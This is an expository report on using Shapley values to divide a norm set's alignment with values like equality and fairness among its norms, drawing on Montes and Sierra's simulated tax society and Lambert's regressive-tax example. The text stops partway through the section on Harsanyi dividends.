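# Shapley values of norms: dividing a norm set's value alignment among its norms

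## Norms, values and the Shapley value

The Shapley value of a norm measures how much one rule contributes to the effect of a whole set of rules on something a society cares about, such as equality or safety. The agents in the society, which the rules govern, may be people, software or both. Montes and Sierra introduced the measure in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and worked out its properties in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). They took it from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies players who can form teams. Lloyd Shapley proposed the original in 1953 as a way to assess a player's prospects in a game, and it has since become a central concept of the field, with economic and political applications (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008).

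The word "value" confusingly has two meanings here. A moral value is something like equality, while a Shapley value is a share of a score. Montes and Sierra describe the Shapley value as a way of allocating credit among norms, so "credit" is a convenient second name for it.

A designer who knows only how well a whole set of norms performs does not know which norm to keep or rewrite. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) report that the field still lacks metrics for how far norms promote or demote values, and call for methods to identify the norms that contribute to a mismatch.

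### Norms and values

Researchers who study multi-agent systems (societies of interacting agents, at least some of them software) use "norm" to mean either a convention, which is a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population without a central authority, or a prescriptive norm, which is a rule that a designer or authority sets. Only prescriptive norms matter here. Some of them leave agents no choice, as when an auction site rejects bids below a minimum. Others can be broken, so the authority relies on detecting and penalising violations.

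Norms are useful when a designer cannot build values into the agents' own reasoning. The host of an online marketplace, for example, usually did not write the programs that trade there and cannot inspect them, but can still set norms for them. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish a strategy, which belongs to an agent's internal decision process, from a norm, which is an external constraint that the designer controls and the agents do not.

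A norm changes the states that actions lead to. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, give the example of a 20% income tax. Receiving a salary raises a person's money by the full amount without the tax, but by only 80% of it with the tax. Many norms have adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate or the size of a parking fine. A norm set, which the technical papers call a normative system, is all the norms in force together, with every parameter fixed.

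Montes and Sierra follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that values are abstract and apply across situations but become concrete goals in each one. For example, equality may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting chores evenly in a household. To compute with a value, the designer therefore has to define what it means in the society at hand, as a function that scores every possible state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly promotes it). All later results depend on this function, including the credit each norm receives.

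### Alignment as a number

Alignment is a norm set's score for a given value. Researchers have computed it from a society's behaviour in two main ways.

Sierra and colleagues base alignment on preferences between states. A preference is a number from −1 to +1 for how much an agent prefers one state to another with respect to a value. Alignment is the average preference for each new state over the one before it, taken over all steps of all possible runs of the society. There are usually far too many runs to list, so they suggest drawing a random sample of runs of fixed length. With x runs of l steps each, alignment is the sum of all the preferences divided by x times l.

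They tried this on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and a defector profits at a cooperator's expense. The candidate norms were no tax on winnings, a flat tax of one third, and a stepped tax that took more from larger winnings. Over 20,000 sampled runs of ten rounds, the stepped tax did best on the strictest reading of equality whenever one player always made the same move. The flat tax did no better than no tax, as one would expect, because it shrinks both players' winnings in the same proportion and the measure compares the gap between them with the larger of the two. When both players moved at random, no norm did better than the others. A norm's alignment therefore depends on how the agents behave as well as on what the norm requires.

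In 2021 Montes and Sierra departed from this scheme in two respects. They scored only the state in which a run ends, and they scored it for the society as a whole, as a tax authority might, instead of agent by agent. Their 2022 paper turns final-state scoring into the general definition:

A(N) = expected value of f(s), where s is the final state of a run under norm set N

Here f is the designer's scoring function for the value. In practice one simulates many runs under the norm set, scores the final state of each, and averages the scores.

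The effect of the switch depends on the form of the preferences. If the preference for a new state is its score minus the old state's score, the intermediate scores cancel along a run, and the average change equals the final score minus the initial score, divided by the number of steps. In that case, both methods rank norm sets identically if all runs start from the same state and have the same length. The strictest reading of equality in the Prisoner's Dilemma has this form. With other preferences, such as those that multiply equality by a player's own gain, the intermediate terms do not cancel, and the two methods can disagree.

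Final-state scoring also has the drawback of ignoring earlier states. A society that spends nine steps in gross inequality and evens out in the tenth and last scores as well as one that was equal throughout. Montes and Sierra accept this as a modelling choice and mention alternatives, such as averaging the score over every state in a run or taking the lowest score.

### Support fixed in advance

A designer could also skip the simulation. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, give each norm a support rate for each value beforehand, from −1 if the norm totally demotes the value to +1 if it totally promotes it. They weight the values by how strongly the society prefers them, and the worth of a norm set is the sum of its norms' weighted support rates. In their example of border control at an airport, a rule that lets all passengers cross without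 further formalities gets +1 for free movement and −1 for safety, while a rule that obliges local passengers to fill in a form gets the reverse.

Because the total is a sum, finding the best norm set becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which off-the-shelf software solved in seconds for 1,000 candidate norms and in minutes for 5,000. But somebody has to supply the rates, and Sierra and colleagues object that the approach takes a norm's support for a value as given and offers no model for assessing it. Montes and Sierra add that only a norm's outcomes can establish its support. The objection seems right wherever people react to rules in ways that are hard to foresee. It has less force when a norm's link to the value is a matter of meaning, as with Serramia and colleagues' example of a funeral dress code that expresses respect.

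The most important difference for dividing credit is that, for Serramia and colleagues, a norm adds the same support to every set that includes it. They recognise that two norms may be incompatible or interchangeable, or that one may be a more general version of another, but these relations affect only which norms may appear together, not their scores.

### Dividing the score

Suppose a town that cares about road safety has two norms, a speed limit and speed cameras, and simulations give the following scores (the numbers are invented).

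| Norms in force | Alignment with safety |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Speed limit only | 0.1 |
| Cameras only | 0 |
| Both | 0.7 |

Few drivers obey a speed limit that nobody checks, and cameras have nothing to enforce without a limit. Each row of the table is a coalition, which can be any subset of the norms, including the empty set. A coalition's worth is its alignment. To score a coalition, the designer has to decide what it means for a norm to be absent. Montes and Sierra replace the absent norm's parameters with baseline settings that represent having no such norm.

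Scoring each norm alone gives 0.1 for the limit and 0 for the cameras, which leaves 0.6 of the 0.7 unassigned. Each norm could instead be scored by how much the town loses when that norm is dropped from the full set. The loss is 0.7 for the limit and 0.6 for the cameras, or 1.3 in total, nearly twice the amount to be divided. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the extreme case of a team that is worth 1 when complete and 0 otherwise. Removing any member loses the full 1, so the scores for a team of ten would add up to 10.

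Shapley's method adds the norms one at a time and records each norm's marginal contribution, which is the amount it adds to the coalition of norms already present. This amount depends on the order in which the norms are added, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Speed limit | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, then cameras | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cameras, then limit | 0.7 | 0 |
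| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The limit gets 0.4 and the cameras get 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The limit keeps the 0.1 that it achieves alone, and the two norms split equally the 0.6 that they achieve only together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The table shows this calculation for two players.

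For a norm set N with n norms, the ordering form of the Shapley value of norm i is

φ(i) = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of A(P ∪ {i}) − A(P)

where P is the set of norms that arrive before i in the order concerned. Many orders give the same P, and collecting them yields the subset form, which is the one Montes and Sierra use as their definition:

φ(i) = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S))

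Here |S| is the number of norms in S. The norms in S can arrive in |S|! orders before i, and the remaining norms can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after it. Multiplying these counts and dividing by n! gives the weight, which is the probability that exactly the norms in S arrive before i in a random order. With four norms, the empty coalition and the coalition of all three others each have weight 1/4, while each single norm and each pair has weight 1/12. Very small and very large coalitions therefore each have more weight than those in between. The subset form has 2^(n − 1) terms for each norm, or eight when there are four norms, compared with 24 orders.

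Both forms assume that the designer has already decided what counts as one norm. Montes and Sierra leave that decision to the designer, but advise that parameters tied together by a constraint should belong to the same norm. The decision affects the credits, so comparing them makes sense only within one way of dividing the rules into norms. Suppose the town lists its cameras as two norms, one for installing them and one for posting fines to the drivers they photograph, and neither has any effect without the other. The rules themselves are unchanged and the total is still 0.7, but the speed limit's credit falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the two camera norms get 0.2 each.

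### Four properties

The main argument for averaging over orders is that it is the only way of dividing the total that has all of the following properties.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole. If norms are added one at a time, in any order, the intermediate scores cancel and the marginal contributions sum to the alignment of the full set minus the alignment of the empty coalition. Game theorists usually set the worth of the empty coalition at zero, but a society without norms can already be fairly equal or quite unsafe. Montes and Sierra therefore prove efficiency for the gain over this baseline, not for alignment itself. If every score in the town's table were 0.2 lower, the full set would have an alignment of 0.5, but the credits would still be 0.4 and 0.3.

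The null player property assigns zero credit to a norm that does not change the alignment of any coalition it joins. A rule about the colour of the camera housings would presumably be one example. A norm with zero credit may still affect alignment, however, because it may help some coalitions and harm others by amounts that average to zero.

Symmetry requires that two norms receive equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The speed limit and the cameras do not quite meet this condition, because the limit adds 0.1 to the empty coalition and the cameras add nothing.

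Additivity means that if a town scores safety and quiet separately and adds the results, each norm's credit for the sum is its credit for safety plus its credit for quiet. Montes and Sierra find this property less useful than the others because it helps only when the designer combines values by weighted addition. In their simulated tax society, they multiply the scores for equality and fairness, so additivity does not apply.

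Lists of the axioms differ slightly. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own three, in which a broader efficiency axiom also covers null players. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the Shapley value is still the only method that satisfies the axioms when they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game at hand. A designer with one norm set and one table of scores therefore doesn't need to consider how a method would divide the worth of every conceivable game. For norms, a subgame is the same table of scores restricted to some of the norms.

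These properties justify using the Shapley value to divide a total, but not to predict what happens when a norm is removed. For example, the cameras have a credit of 0.3, but the town would lose 0.6 by switching them off.

### When norms do not interact

Suppose alignment is a plain sum, as in the scheme of Serramia and colleagues. Each norm i has a fixed score a(i), and a coalition is worth the total of its members' scores. Adding norm i then raises a coalition's worth by exactly a(i), whichever norms it already contains. The Shapley value of norm i is an average of these marginal contributions, so it also equals a(i).

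In the airport example, one norm set that Serramia and colleagues allow lets all passengers cross freely and requires locals to fill in a form. Before any weighting, the two norms' safety scores are −1 and +1, which sum to 0. Their Shapley values for safety are also −1 and +1, so the calculation returns the numbers that the designer put in. Free crossing might do less harm to safety when locals have to fill in a form, but a sum of fixed scores cannot reflect that.

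The method is therefore worth the effort only when norms interact, meaning that a coalition has an effect its members do not produce separately or in smaller groups. In the town, no pair of fixed scores fits the table. Scores of 0.1 for the speed limit and 0 for cameras are correct for each norm alone, but they add up to 0.1, and the simulation gives 0.7 for the two together. Scores of 0.4 and 0.3 add up to the correct total, but cameras without a speed limit have a value of 0, not 0.3.

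## A simulated tax society with four norms

To replace the town's invented scores with real ones, a designer has to simulate a society under each coalition of norms and score the outcome. Montes and Sierra do this for a toy tax system, in which an authority collects taxes, catches some of the agents who try to evade them, and redistributes the money. They do not intend it as a model of real tax policy. Four norms form only sixteen coalitions, so simulating them all is easy.

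### The society and its norms

The society has 200 agents. Each starts with a random amount of money between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The simulation ranks the agents by wealth, splits them into five segments of 40, from the poorest (segment 1) to the richest (segment 5), and updates the segments as wealth changes. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to skip their taxes, and the other 190 always pay. Montes and Sierra left out decision-making by the agents to keep the example simple, and they describe the number of evaders as arbitrary.

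Four norms with twelve parameters between them govern each step:

- The tax norm sets a tax rate for each segment, from 0 to 100% of an agent's current wealth.
- The redistribution norm divides the common fund among the segments. The five shares must add up to 100%, and the members of a segment split their share equally.
- The detection norm sets the chance of catching each evader at each step. It cannot exceed 50%, to reflect the difficulties of real tax authorities.
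- The fine norm sets a surcharge, from 0 to 100%, that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax.

In each step, the authority collects taxes and fines. A caught evader never pays more than it owns, so nobody goes into debt. The fund then grows by 5% and goes back to all agents, including the evaders.

These norms depend heavily on one another. A fine has no effect unless the authority catches somebody, and catching an evader has no effect if the evader then owes neither tax nor fine. Redistribution needs money in the fund. So at least six of the sixteen coalitions leave everyone's wealth unchanged: the empty coalition, each norm other than the tax norm on its own, and redistribution combined with either detection or the fine. Detection and the fine together may have an effect without a tax, but only if the fine is a percentage of the evader's wealth rather than of the evaded tax, which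 is unclear from the published descriptions.

### Scoring equality and fairness

Montes and Sierra define equality through the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It is the average wealth gap between two agents, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything. The score is

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

At the start, the average wealth is about 50 and the average gap between two agents is about 33. The Gini index is therefore about 1/3, and the equality score is about 0.33.

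Fairness means that evaders end up poor. If p is the proportion of evaders in the poorest segment at the end of a run, then

fairness = 2p − 1

At the start, about two of the ten evaders are in the poorest segment by chance, which gives a score of −0.6. The score reflects a narrow idea of fairness. An evader in segment 2 is as much a failure as one in segment 5, and the score doesn't measure what happens to agents who pay.

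Montes and Sierra score the two values combined by multiplying their separate scores, and they make the product negative if both scores are negative. Otherwise, a society that was both unequal and unfair would get a positive score. They describe the product as a demanding standard, because it is high only when both scores are high. Oddly, if all the evaders escape into the upper segments, so that fairness is −1, an increase in equality from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the combined score from −0.3 to −0.9.

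### The parameters

Montes and Sierra set the parameters with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 100 random settings, repeatedly blends well-aligned ones to make new ones, and keeps the best five unchanged. It stops when a setting scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without improvement, or after 500 rounds. They ran it once for each target and got these results, with percentages for segments listed from poorest to richest.

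| | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% |
| Redistribution shares | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% |
| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Under the equality set, all segments pay similar rates, so the rich pay more in absolute terms, and payouts are fairly even. Final wealth falls within a narrow range, although most evaders are among the richest.

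The fairness set has a detection chance and fine close to those of the equality set, but Montes and Sierra conclude that it pushes evaders down mainly by moving money from the upper segments, where undetected evaders gather, to the middle. The parameters also suggest a more direct explanation. A caught evader in segment 4 or 5 owes a tax of 66% or more plus a fine of 56%, which together exceed its wealth whether the fine is a percentage of that wealth or of the tax. An evader has only about a 0.25% chance of escaping detection ten times in a row. Once in the poorest segment, it shares 2% of the fund with 39 others and has almost no way back up.

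The "optimal" equality and fairness sets are not necessarily the best, because the search stops as soon as a setting passes 0.9. Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2022), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, used the same norms and equality score with other search algorithms and found settings that scored above 0.999 for equality. The comparison is not exact because their number of evaders was random. The Shapley values describe one particular setting, and another setting with an equally high score could divide the credit differently.

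### Removing a norm

In the tax society, Montes and Sierra's baseline has tax rates of 0%, a redistribution share of 20% for every segment, no chance of detection and no fine. Removing redistribution and the fine from the fairness set resets the shares to 20% each and the fine to 0%, but keeps the set's tax rates and 45% chance of detection. Adding the fine norm to the coalition of the two remaining norms restores the 56% fine and leaves the shares at 20%.

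By their definition, a baseline is good if the society's state stays the same after any number of steps when every norm is at its baseline, in every run and not just on average. They checked by simulation that their baseline meets this condition. They have no general method for finding such baselines and relied on intuition, which was easy here because the agents only pay and receive money.

Freezing the society leaves the redistribution shares open. They must add up to 100%, so they can't all be zero, but any split freezes the society equally well because the fund is empty. Making the shares equal is therefore a further choice, and it affects the results.

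### Why the credits add up to the gain

Suppose the norms arrive in the order tax, detection, fine, redistribution. Writing T, D, F and R for the norms, N for the full set and ∅ for the empty coalition, their marginal contributions are

A(T) − A(∅)

A(T, D) − A(T)

A(T, D, F) − A(T, D)

A(N) − A(T, D, F)

The intermediate scores cancel, and the four lines add up to A(N) − A(∅). The other 23 orders give the same total, so the averages over all the orders add up to it as well:

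φ(T) + φ(D) + φ(F) + φ(R) = A(N) − A(∅)

The empty coalition is the baseline. Nothing changes under it, so A(∅) is the average score of the starting states. The credits divide up the change in average score between the starting states and the states reached under the norms.

A designer might prefer credits that add up to the alignment itself. Montes and Sierra point out that this would require a baseline with an alignment of exactly zero, and they do not know whether such a baseline always exists or is unique. It would also be hard to interpret, because it would contain just enough regulation to make the society neutral towards the value.

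### Null norms, symmetric norms and monotone sets

A norm with zero credit is not always a null norm, meaning one that has no effect in any coalition, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. In a monotone norm set, adding a norm never lowers alignment, so no contribution is negative. A norm's credit is its Shapley value, which averages its contributions over all orders of adding the norms, and every coalition without the norm comes before it in at least one order. In a monotone set, the average can therefore be zero only if every contribution is zero, which means the norm is null.

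Montes and Sierra show that symmetric norms get the same credit by pairing each order of the norms with the order in which the two trade places. The first norm's contribution in one order equals the second's in the other, so their average contributions are equal.

Detection and the fine come close to being symmetric in the tax society. Neither has any effect alone, or with redistribution alone. They differ only when there are taxes, because a caught evader then has to pay the tax even if there is no fine, whereas a fine without detection still has no effect. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives

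φ(D) − φ(F) = 1/6 × [A(T, D) − A(T)] + 1/3 × [A(T, R, D) − A(T, R)]

The difference between the two credits therefore depends only on how much it helps to catch evaders without fining them.

To test whether a set is monotone, Montes and Sierra compare each coalition with every coalition formed by adding one norm to it. If alignment ever falls, the set fails. They don't need to compare coalitions that differ by two or more norms, because if adding one norm never lowers alignment, adding several in turn doesn't either. Four norms require 32 comparisons. Montes and Sierra call this a brute-force approach and do not recommend it in general. However, the Shapley values use the same 32 differences, so the test needs no extra simulations once the designer has scored all the coalitions.

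Only the equality set passed. The fairness set failed because evaders gain when the authority collects taxes but never catches anyone. They keep all their money and receive payouts as well, so they rise out of the poorest segment. Adding the tax norm to the empty coalition should therefore lower fairness from its starting score of about −0.6 towards −1.

### The twelve Shapley values

The table gives the norms' Shapley values from the 2022 paper, along with the figures needed to check their sums. The Shapley values for each moral value are for the norm set that the search produced for it.

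| | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of the rows above | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Alignment of the full set | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Alignment of the baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Alignment minus baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The tax norm accounts for 0.50 of the norm set's 0.61 alignment with equality. Montes and Sierra infer that wealth gaps shrink as soon as the authority collects the taxes. In 2021 they added that paying out the fund roughly equally would shift everyone's wealth upwards without narrowing the distribution.

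This explanation leaves out how the Gini index works. The index measures the wealth gaps between agents relative to average wealth, so a tax that takes the same proportion from everyone leaves it unchanged, while an equal payment to everyone lowers it. In a rough calculation that uses the equality set's parameters and ignores evaders, the five segments start with average wealth of about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the Gini index of these five numbers is 0.320. Collecting the taxes lowers it only to 0.315. Paying the fund out in equal shares then lowers it to 0.220. Using the set's own shares instead would lower it to 0.208.

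So the payout accounts for nearly all of the effect in the first step, yet redistribution gets a credit of only 0.03, because the authority still pays out the fund in equal shares when the redistribution norm is absent. The norm gets credit only for improving on that baseline, while the tax norm gets credit for both raising the money and paying it out equally. The tax norm's credit of 0.50 is correct for this baseline, but it doesn't show that collecting taxes alone reduces inequality.

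Montes and Sierra also conclude from the monotonicity test that the other three norms are null or close to null for equality. None of them has a credit of zero, so the theorem about null norms doesn't apply. Their credits still limit their effects, because the removal loss has a weight of 1/4 in a norm's Shapley value and no other contribution in a monotone set is negative. The removal loss therefore cannot be more than four times the credit. That limit is about 0.04 for the fine, 0.12 for redistribution and 0.28 for detection, before allowing for rounding. "Close to null" is fair for the fine, but the credits alone do not establish it for detection.

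The test also answers a question Montes and Sierra raised in 2021, whether large fines might harm equality. Because the equality set is monotone, adding the fine does not lower equality in any coalition. This does not follow from the fine's credit of 0.01 alone, since that credit is an average and could combine harm in some coalitions with benefits in others.

Redistribution, detection and the fine have similar credits for fairness, all well above that of the tax norm. Montes and Sierra reason that the authority must first detect evaders, who would otherwise become the richest agents, and then direct money towards the middle segments, where most agents pay their taxes. They note that redistribution matters as much as the two norms aimed only at evaders, even though it also harms agents who pay. In the keynote talk *Machines that now what matters*, Sierra (2025) summed up the results as collecting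 taxes for equality and dealing with cheaters for fairness. The fairness half of that summary leaves out redistribution, which has a credit of 0.45.

The similar credits make sense given how the fairness set treats evaders. Without a fine, a caught evader pays only what its neighbours pay at every step, and it still escapes detection more than half the time. The credits for detection and the fine differ by 0.04, and the two weights in the formula for that difference add up to 1/2, so catching evaders without fining them raises fairness by only about 0.08 on average. Redistribution matters because equal shares would let an evader who has lost everything recover, while the fairness set gives the poorest segment a tenth of an equal share.

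The credits for the combined value look more like those for fairness than for equality. Montes and Sierra were surprised that the tax norm, which dominates for equality, gets zero credit here. The combined set is not monotone, so the tax norm is not necessarily null. Its helpful and harmful contributions may cancel.

### A missing 0.05

The sums for equality and fairness are exactly right. The baselines are also close to the values the starting conditions imply, which are 0.34 for equality (slightly above the 0.33 for an infinitely large society) and −0.60 for fairness.

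The four credits in the combined column sum to 0.83, but a table in the 2022 paper's appendix, which Montes and Sierra use to confirm that the credits add up to the gain, gives their sum as 0.88. Rounding each credit and the printed sum could change each figure by up to 0.005, which explains at most 0.025, half the gap. If both tables come from the same calculation, random variation between simulations can't explain the gap either, because any error in the credits would carry over into their sum. Either one of the printed figures is wrong or the two tables come from separate calculations. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2022 paper, reprints the four credits unchanged.

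The combined baseline looks slightly wrong too. In the starting societies, being an evader has nothing to do with wealth, so the average combined score should be the average equality score times the average fairness score, 0.34 × −0.60, or about −0.20. The paper reports −0.22, a bigger difference than one would expect by chance over 500 runs. A baseline of −0.20 would reduce the gain to 0.86 and the gap to about 0.03, still a little more than rounding could produce.

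If the missing 0.05 belongs to a single norm, it could be any of the four. The tax norm's credit for the combined value may then be 0.05 instead of zero, still far below the others. Montes and Sierra have published their code, so rerunning it should reveal the error.

### How much noise the credits contain

Montes and Sierra estimate alignment by averaging the final scores of 500 runs of ten steps each. Another 500 runs would give a slightly different average. The typical size of this error, the standard error, is s/√500, where s is the standard deviation of the final scores. All scores lie between −1 and +1, so s is at most 1 and the standard error is at most 0.045.

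A Shapley value for one of four norms combines sixteen such averages, four with a weight of 1/4 and twelve with a weight of 1/12, some added and some subtracted. If the errors are independent and about equally large, the standard error of a Shapley value is that of a single average multiplied by

√(4 × (1/4)² + 12 × (1/12)²) = √(1/3) ≈ 0.58

This gives a standard error of at most 0.026 for one norm's credit. For the difference between two norms' credits, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 0.75 and a standard error of at most 0.033. A difference of 0.07 or more is therefore over two standard errors even in the worst case, and by the usual rule of thumb is unlikely to be noise.

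The real noise is probably much lower. Equality scores hardly vary between random societies of 200 agents. Their standard deviation at the start is about 0.03, so the standard error of an average is about 0.002. Fairness varies more because it depends on only ten evaders. If the evaders' outcomes were independent, s would be at most 0.32, and a difference of about 0.02 between two credits would be large enough to trust. But evaders face the same taxes and payouts, so their outcomes may be linked, and the true threshold for trusting a difference is between 0.02 and 0.07.

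| Comparison | Difference | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality: tax over detection | 0.43 | Yes |
| Equality: detection over fine | 0.06 | Probably |
| Fairness: fine over tax | 0.23 | Yes |
| Fairness: detection over fine | 0.04 | Uncertain |
| Fairness: detection over redistribution | 0.01 | No |
| Combined: detection over tax | 0.25 | Yes |
| Combined: fine over detection | 0.06 | Uncertain |

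For the combined value, the missing 0.05 is a bigger problem than the noise because it is almost large enough to reverse the ranking of detection and the fine.

The monotonicity test provides some indirect evidence that the noise is low. At least nine of its 32 comparisons are between coalitions that behave identically, such as redistribution alone and no norms at all. If every average had its own independent error, about half of such comparisons would show a small fall in alignment, and the equality set would have had less than a 1% chance of passing. Since it passed, Montes and Sierra probably either used the same random starting societies for every coalition or ignored very small falls. Reusing the starting societies would remove much of the noise from the credits, because a society that started out unusually equal would affect both sides of each comparison.

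The differences between the two papers are also consistent with low noise. The 2021 paper has no combined value, but its parameters and alignments for equality and fairness are the same as in 2022, as are six of the eight Shapley values. Detection's credit for equality went from 0.08 to 0.07, and the fine's credit for fairness went from 0.41 to 0.42. Rerunning the simulations would be expected to produce changes of 0.01, although Montes and Sierra do not explain them. The 2021 credits add up to 0.62 and 1.51, each 0.01 away from the corresponding gain, which rounding could explain.

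The interpretation changed more than the numbers did. In 2021 Montes and Sierra interpreted the fine's third place for fairness as a sign that an extra penalty matters less once the authority has caught the evaders and sent their money elsewhere. In 2022 they put the fine at about the same level as redistribution. The later reading is safer because a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 may be just noise.

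## A regressive tax that reduces inequality

In the tax society, the tax norm has a Shapley value of zero for the combined value, although the other three norms can do little without it. A smaller example, devised by the economist Peter Lambert, helps explain how this can happen. *The Analytics of Fiscal Redistribution* (Lustig, Enami and Aranda, 2016) reproduces it from Lambert's 2001 textbook. The example has four people, one tax and one set of transfers, so the numbers are easy to check by hand.

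### Lambert's example

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original income | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Tax | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Transfer | 21 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 42 |
| Final income | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The tax is regressive, taking 60% of the poorest person's income and 37.5% of the richest person's. On its own, it makes incomes more unequal, but the transfers achieve complete equality only with the tax in place. The equality score is again 1 minus twice the Gini index.

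| Norms in force | Incomes | Gini index | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Tax only | 4, 11, 18, 25 | 0.302 | 0.397 |
| Transfers only | 31, 34, 37, 40 | 0.053 | 0.894 |
| Both | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1 |

The tax takes 3 more from each person than from the next poorer one. It narrows the gap between neighbouring original incomes by 30%, from 10 to 7, but lowers average income by 42%. The gaps therefore grow relative to the average, which raises the Gini index. After the transfers, the gap is only 3, and the same tax closes it completely. Lustig and colleagues explain that the tax is regressive relative to original incomes but progressive relative to incomes after transfers, where it takes 19% of the poorest person's 31 and 37.5% of the richest person's 40.

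Economists often measure progressivity with the Kakwani index, which compares how unequally people pay a tax with how unequally they earn. It is positive for a progressive tax and negative for a regressive one, and for Lambert's tax it is −0.071. A formula in the slides by Lustig and colleagues implies that adding a tax to a transfer reduces inequality if the tax's Kakwani index is above −r, where r is the amount by which the transfer alone lowers the Gini index. Here r is 0.197, so the tax could be considerably more regressive and still reduce inequality. The formula assumes that the income ranking stays the same.

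Cases like this seem to be uncommon. *How Accurate is the Kakwani Index* (2022) uses data from 39 countries and finds that the index is rarely wrong, except for indirect taxes, such as sales taxes.

### A credit close to zero

With two norms, the Shapley value is the average over two orders.

| Order of arrival | Tax | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, then transfers | −0.103 | 0.603 |
| Transfers, then tax | 0.106 | 0.394 |
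| Average | 0.001 | 0.499 |

The transfers get almost all the credit for the gain of 0.5. A designer who abolished the tax because its credit is only 0.001 would see equality fall from 1 to 0.894.

The credit is so small because the tax alone lowers equality by almost as much as it raises equality when added to the transfers. A slight change to the tax can make the credit negative. Suppose the poorest person pays 7 instead of 6 and the richest pays 14 instead of 15. The tax alone then lowers equality by 0.155, and adding it to the transfers raises equality by 0.076, so its credit is −0.040. Abolishing the tax while keeping the transfers would still make incomes less equal.

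Lustig and colleagues mention this possible conflict of signs as a drawback of the Shapley value, but do not say how serious it is. Enami, Lustig and Aranda (2017), in *Analytic Foundations*, show that one can always tell whether a tax is equalizing from the sign of its "marginal contribution", their term for what this report calls the removal loss, the difference the tax makes when everything else is in place. This is nearly true by definition, because they call a tax equalizing if inequality is lower with it than without it. But removal losses again do not add up to the gain. In Lambert's example they total 0.709 instead of 0.5.

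Lambert's own formula divides the gain in yet another way. If g is the tax and b the transfer, each as a share of total original income, then

total fall in Gini = [(1 − g) × fall from the tax alone + (1 + b) × fall from the transfers alone] / (1 − g + b)

Both g and b are 0.42 here, so the denominator is 1. The tax alone raises the Gini index by 0.052, and the transfers alone lower it by 0.197. Counting a fall as positive, the weighted terms are −0.03 for the tax and 0.28 for the transfers, which add up to the full fall of 0.25. Without the tax, the fall would be only 0.197 rather than 0.28, because setting g to zero also raises the denominator to 1.42.

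### Where the interaction comes from

The two norms interact only because the equality score divides income gaps by the average income. If the designer measured inequality by the gaps in money alone, the gap between neighbours would be 10 with neither norm, 7 with the tax, 3 with the transfers and 0 with both. The tax would close 3 of the gap and the transfers 7, whichever came first. The tax would then get 30% of the credit, and its credit would equal its removal loss. Whether two norms interact therefore depends partly on how the designer defines the value.

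The credits also depend on who pays for the transfers. Lambert's transfers continue in full when the tax is absent, so the money must come from outside the example. In the tax society, payouts come only from the common fund. If Lambert's transfers also depended on the tax, transfers without a tax would leave equality at 0.5. The tax would get a credit of 0.198 and the transfers 0.302, and abolishing the tax would remove the whole gain of 0.5.

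### Harsanyi dividends

A credit of 0.001 does not reveal whether a norm does nothing or does harm in one coalition and good in another. Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, do reveal this. The dividend of a coalition S is its gain over the baseline minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it:

d(S) = A(S) − A(∅) − the sum of d(T), over all non-empty coalitions T that are smaller than S and contained in it

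For a single norm, there are no smaller coalitions to subtract, so the dividend is simply the norm's effect on its own. In Lambert's example:

- Tax: 0.397 − 0.500 = −0.103
- Transfers: 0.894 − 0.500 = 0.394
- Tax and transfers together: 1 − 0.500 + 0.103 − 0.394 = 0.209

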